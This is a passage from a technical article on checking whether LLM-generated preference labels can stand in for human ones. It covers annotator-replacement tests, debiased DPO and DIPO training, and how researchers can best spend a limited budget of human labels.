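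The model beats an annotator if the share of items it wins or ties is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus ε, an allowance for the lower cost of model labels. Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators after a correction for multiple tests.

The choice of ε can decide the result. Suppose that on 100 items the model agrees better with the other annotators on 20, the annotator does on 22, and they tie on 58. Counting ties for both, the model scores 78% and the annotator 80%, a difference of 2 points with a standard error of 6.5. The model wins with ε = 0.2, where it is 18 points inside the allowance (p = 0.003), but not with ε = 0.1, where it is 8 points inside (p = 0.11). In the paper's data, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when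 ε was above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some kind of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, the dataset most like alignment preference data. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority there on 68% of items but did not beat any of the three experts, even with an allowance of 0.2. Results also varied within a dataset of skin lesion images, where all the models that could read images passed on questions about colour but struggled with shape.

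This test works best when the same people label many items, but preference datasets often spread the work over a large pool of people. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for repeat annotators. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label, and measures how much agreement changes. The model passes if the increase in disagreement is clearly below 10%. Of 201 model-dataset combinations, 71 passed with a standard step-by-step prompt and 95 with each model's best prompt. About 100 items were often enough for the test.

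Passing the test means little unless the human annotators agree with each other. In simulations, a model that labelled at random began to pass when human agreement, corrected for chance, fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2, and most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fell below that. If AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers each picked the more popular response 74% of the time, as estimated earlier, their chance-corrected agreement would be about 0.23, just above the minimum.

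A model can also pass overall but miss the preferences of a particular group. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when tested against the whole pool of annotators. Only Gemma 3 12B also passed within each of 13 demographic groups, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators.

Neither test detects errors that people and the model share, or measures whether the model treats two data methods equally. Passing is therefore a reason to use a model to label similar items, but a comparison of methods still needs the correction. A model that fails can still be useful in a corrected estimate, because the correction doesn't assume the model is as good as a person.

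Both replacement tests need several human labels per item. But for estimating a win rate, one label on each of 400 prompts is better than four labels on each of 100, because preferences vary across prompts as well as across people.

### Correcting the labels used for training

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same correction to training. Their first method, debiased DPO, starts with the ordinary DPO loss on a large set of AI-labelled pairs. On a smaller set of pairs with both kinds of label, it estimates how much the AI labels distort the loss, and subtracts that:

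debiased loss = loss on AI labels − average of w × (loss with AI label − loss with human label)

If the two labels for a pair agree, the correction is zero. If they differ, the correction subtracts the loss for the AI's choice and adds the loss for the person's choice. Let m be how much higher the model in training scores the person's choice than the other response. The correction is then −w × m, because log σ(m) − log σ(−m) = m. The ordinary loss levels off as m grows, but this term keeps falling, so a model that memorised the pair could lower its loss without limit. The theory avoids this by assuming bounded scores. In practice, the risk seems a good reason to keep training short or limit the correction.

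The weight w adjusts for human-labelled pairs that came from a different language model than the AI-labelled pairs. It is the probability that the model behind the AI-labelled data would write both responses, divided by the probability that the model behind the human-labelled data would write them. In principle, this lets a developer reuse an old human dataset. But the weights can become extreme for long texts. If one model gives each word of a 100-word response a 10% higher probability, the ratio for that response is 1.1^100, or nearly 14,000, and a few pairs would dominate the correction. Weights also can't recover people's opinions of responses that the older model would almost never write.

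The second method, debiased identity preference optimisation (DIPO), trains the model to raise the probability that people prefer its responses to those of its starting version, without assuming the Bradley–Terry formula. During training, the model writes new responses, an AI judge estimates that probability, and human-labelled pairs correct the estimate.

Only two of the eight experiments used labels from real people. In most of the eight, Xia and colleagues made the "AI" labels by randomly flipping 40% of the "human" labels, then restored the original labels for a fifth of the pairs. The table gives win rates after training on the uncorrected mixture, the mixture with debiasing, and all the "human" labels.

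| Method and task | "Human" labels | "AI" labels | Scorer | Mixture | Debiased | All "human" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, film reviews | GPT-4o-mini | Random flips | Sentiment classifier | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| DPO, summaries | People | Random flips | GPT-4o-mini | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| DPO, dialogue | People | Random flips | GPT-4o-mini | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| DPO, dialogue | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-30B | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |
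| IPO, film reviews | GPT-4o-mini | Random flips | Sentiment classifier | 79.9% | 87.4% | 96.4% |
| IPO, summaries | Qwen3-1.7B | Random flips | Qwen3-1.7B | 66.2% | 71.7% | 85.3% |
| IPO, dialogue | Qwen3-1.7B | Random flips | Qwen3-1.7B | 57.2% | 60.3% | 64.8% |
| IPO, summaries | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B | gpt-oss-20b | 77.6% | 79.0% | 84.3% |

Debiasing beat the uncorrected mixture every time, but it helped less in the two experiments in which a different model supplied the AI labels. Those experiments are closer to the real problem, because the methods are meant to correct bias and random flips are noise. With human labels and random flips, debiased DPO closed about 90% of the gap between the mixture and all-human labels. With a weaker model's labels, it closed 60%. DIPO closed only 21% in the corresponding experiment.

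The experiments omit an important comparison with training on the human-labelled fifth of the data alone. With 40% of labels flipped, the AI labels agree with the human ones on 60% of pairs, and both debiased methods apply the full correction (λ = 1). When estimating a win rate near 50%, a full correction at that level of agreement has a variance of at least 0.40/n, compared with 0.25/n for the n human labels alone. Training is more complicated than averaging, but the AI labels may have added little or even made the results worse. A version of DIPO that gives the human labels extra weight did better than plain DIPO in every experiment, which is consistent with this possibility.

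The experiments show that the methods can partly recover a known preference from mixed labels. But nobody asked people to judge the trained models' outputs, so we don't know whether people would prefer those models.

### Where to spend human labels

A researcher with a limited budget should first buy human labels on the final models' outputs, after all training and selection. After optimisation, the simulator's error is probably larger on these outputs than on the original pairs, and the error on outputs is the one that affects the result. For a filter, researchers can also label a sample of its decisions, as Skywork's developers did for kept and flipped pairs. Those labels can explain why the filter works, but they don't replace a check on outputs.

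Most of those labels should go to direct human comparisons between the method that did best in simulation and the baseline, because the paper's main claim is that this method beats the baseline. With 400 labels, which cost $120 at AlpacaFarm's price, a direct comparison has a standard error of 2.5 points. Splitting the labels to compare each model with a third one gives a standard error of 5 points on the difference between their win rates. If all three models are about equally good, the expected difference is about the same size either way, so splitting would take four times as many labels to detect it as reliably.

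Four hundred human labels can overturn a large simulated advantage but are too few to confirm a small one. Distinguishing a 52% win rate from 50% takes about 2,400 human labels, or about 2,000 with a simulator as good as the one in the worked example. If money is left, testing a method that the simulator ranked low would be useful, since otherwise nobody will find out if the simulator wrongly rejected it.

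Items on which two simulators disagree should get somewhat more than their share of human labels. Suppose two simulators disagree on 2,000 of 10,000 comparisons, and people contradict the main simulator on half of the disputed items and 15% of the rest. The corrected estimate is most precise when each group is sampled in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of the human–simulator difference, which is roughly √0.50 for disputed items and √0.15 for the rest. Out of 400 labels, about 125 should go to disputed items, compared with about 80 in a simple random sample. This improves precision only as much as adding 8% more labels would, but the extra labels on disputed items also show which simulator is right more often.

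The researcher then has to weight the labels to correct for the uneven sampling. Each label on a disputed item represents 2,000/125 = 16 comparisons, and each of the other 275 labels represents 8,000/275, or about 29. If people prefer the new method on 40% of the disputed items and 58% of the rest, the correct average is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 58 = 54.4%. Averaging all 400 labels equally would give 52.4%. The researcher also can't skip the undisputed items, because simulators can agree and still be wrong, as Kohli's judges sometimes were.

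The most expensive check is to retrain at least two methods on human labels, as AlpacaFarm did. If only the outputs are checked, the models being compared were still trained on simulated labels, which can make a good method look bad, as they did with PPO in AlpacaFarm. Labelling 10,000 pairs would cost $3,000. Two training algorithms or two filters can share one set of labels, but two active selection rules need labels for different pairs, so checking them costs up to twice as much.

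### What to report without a human study

A paper without these checks should limit its claim to what it tested, for example that a method learns a particular reward model's preferences from fewer labels. It should name the exact models that generated, labelled, filtered and scored the data, and state whether they share a developer, base model or training data. It should also repeat the final scoring with an unrelated judge, which takes little extra work, and report the result even if the ranking changes. Finally, it should describe how the method changed obvious features such as length, so readers can see where a judge's bias might matter.

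Some recent papers disclose such limits. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of LLM judges, identifies the results that depend on a small language model's decisions, directs readers to those that don't, and states that no person audited the scoring. It lists the judge and scoring method for every run. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that human experts scored only 15 of its 54 code-quality items. A model calibrated on the experts' scores labelled the other 39, so most of the paper's agreement figures measure agreement with another model. The paper also warns that all the models it used belong to one family.

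A paper with a few human labels should report who the annotators were, how they were trained and how well they agreed, as Calderon and colleagues recommend, because a model can look good when compared with careless annotators. It should also publish the outputs of every method, including the ones that lost, so that another team could run the $120 comparison without training anything.
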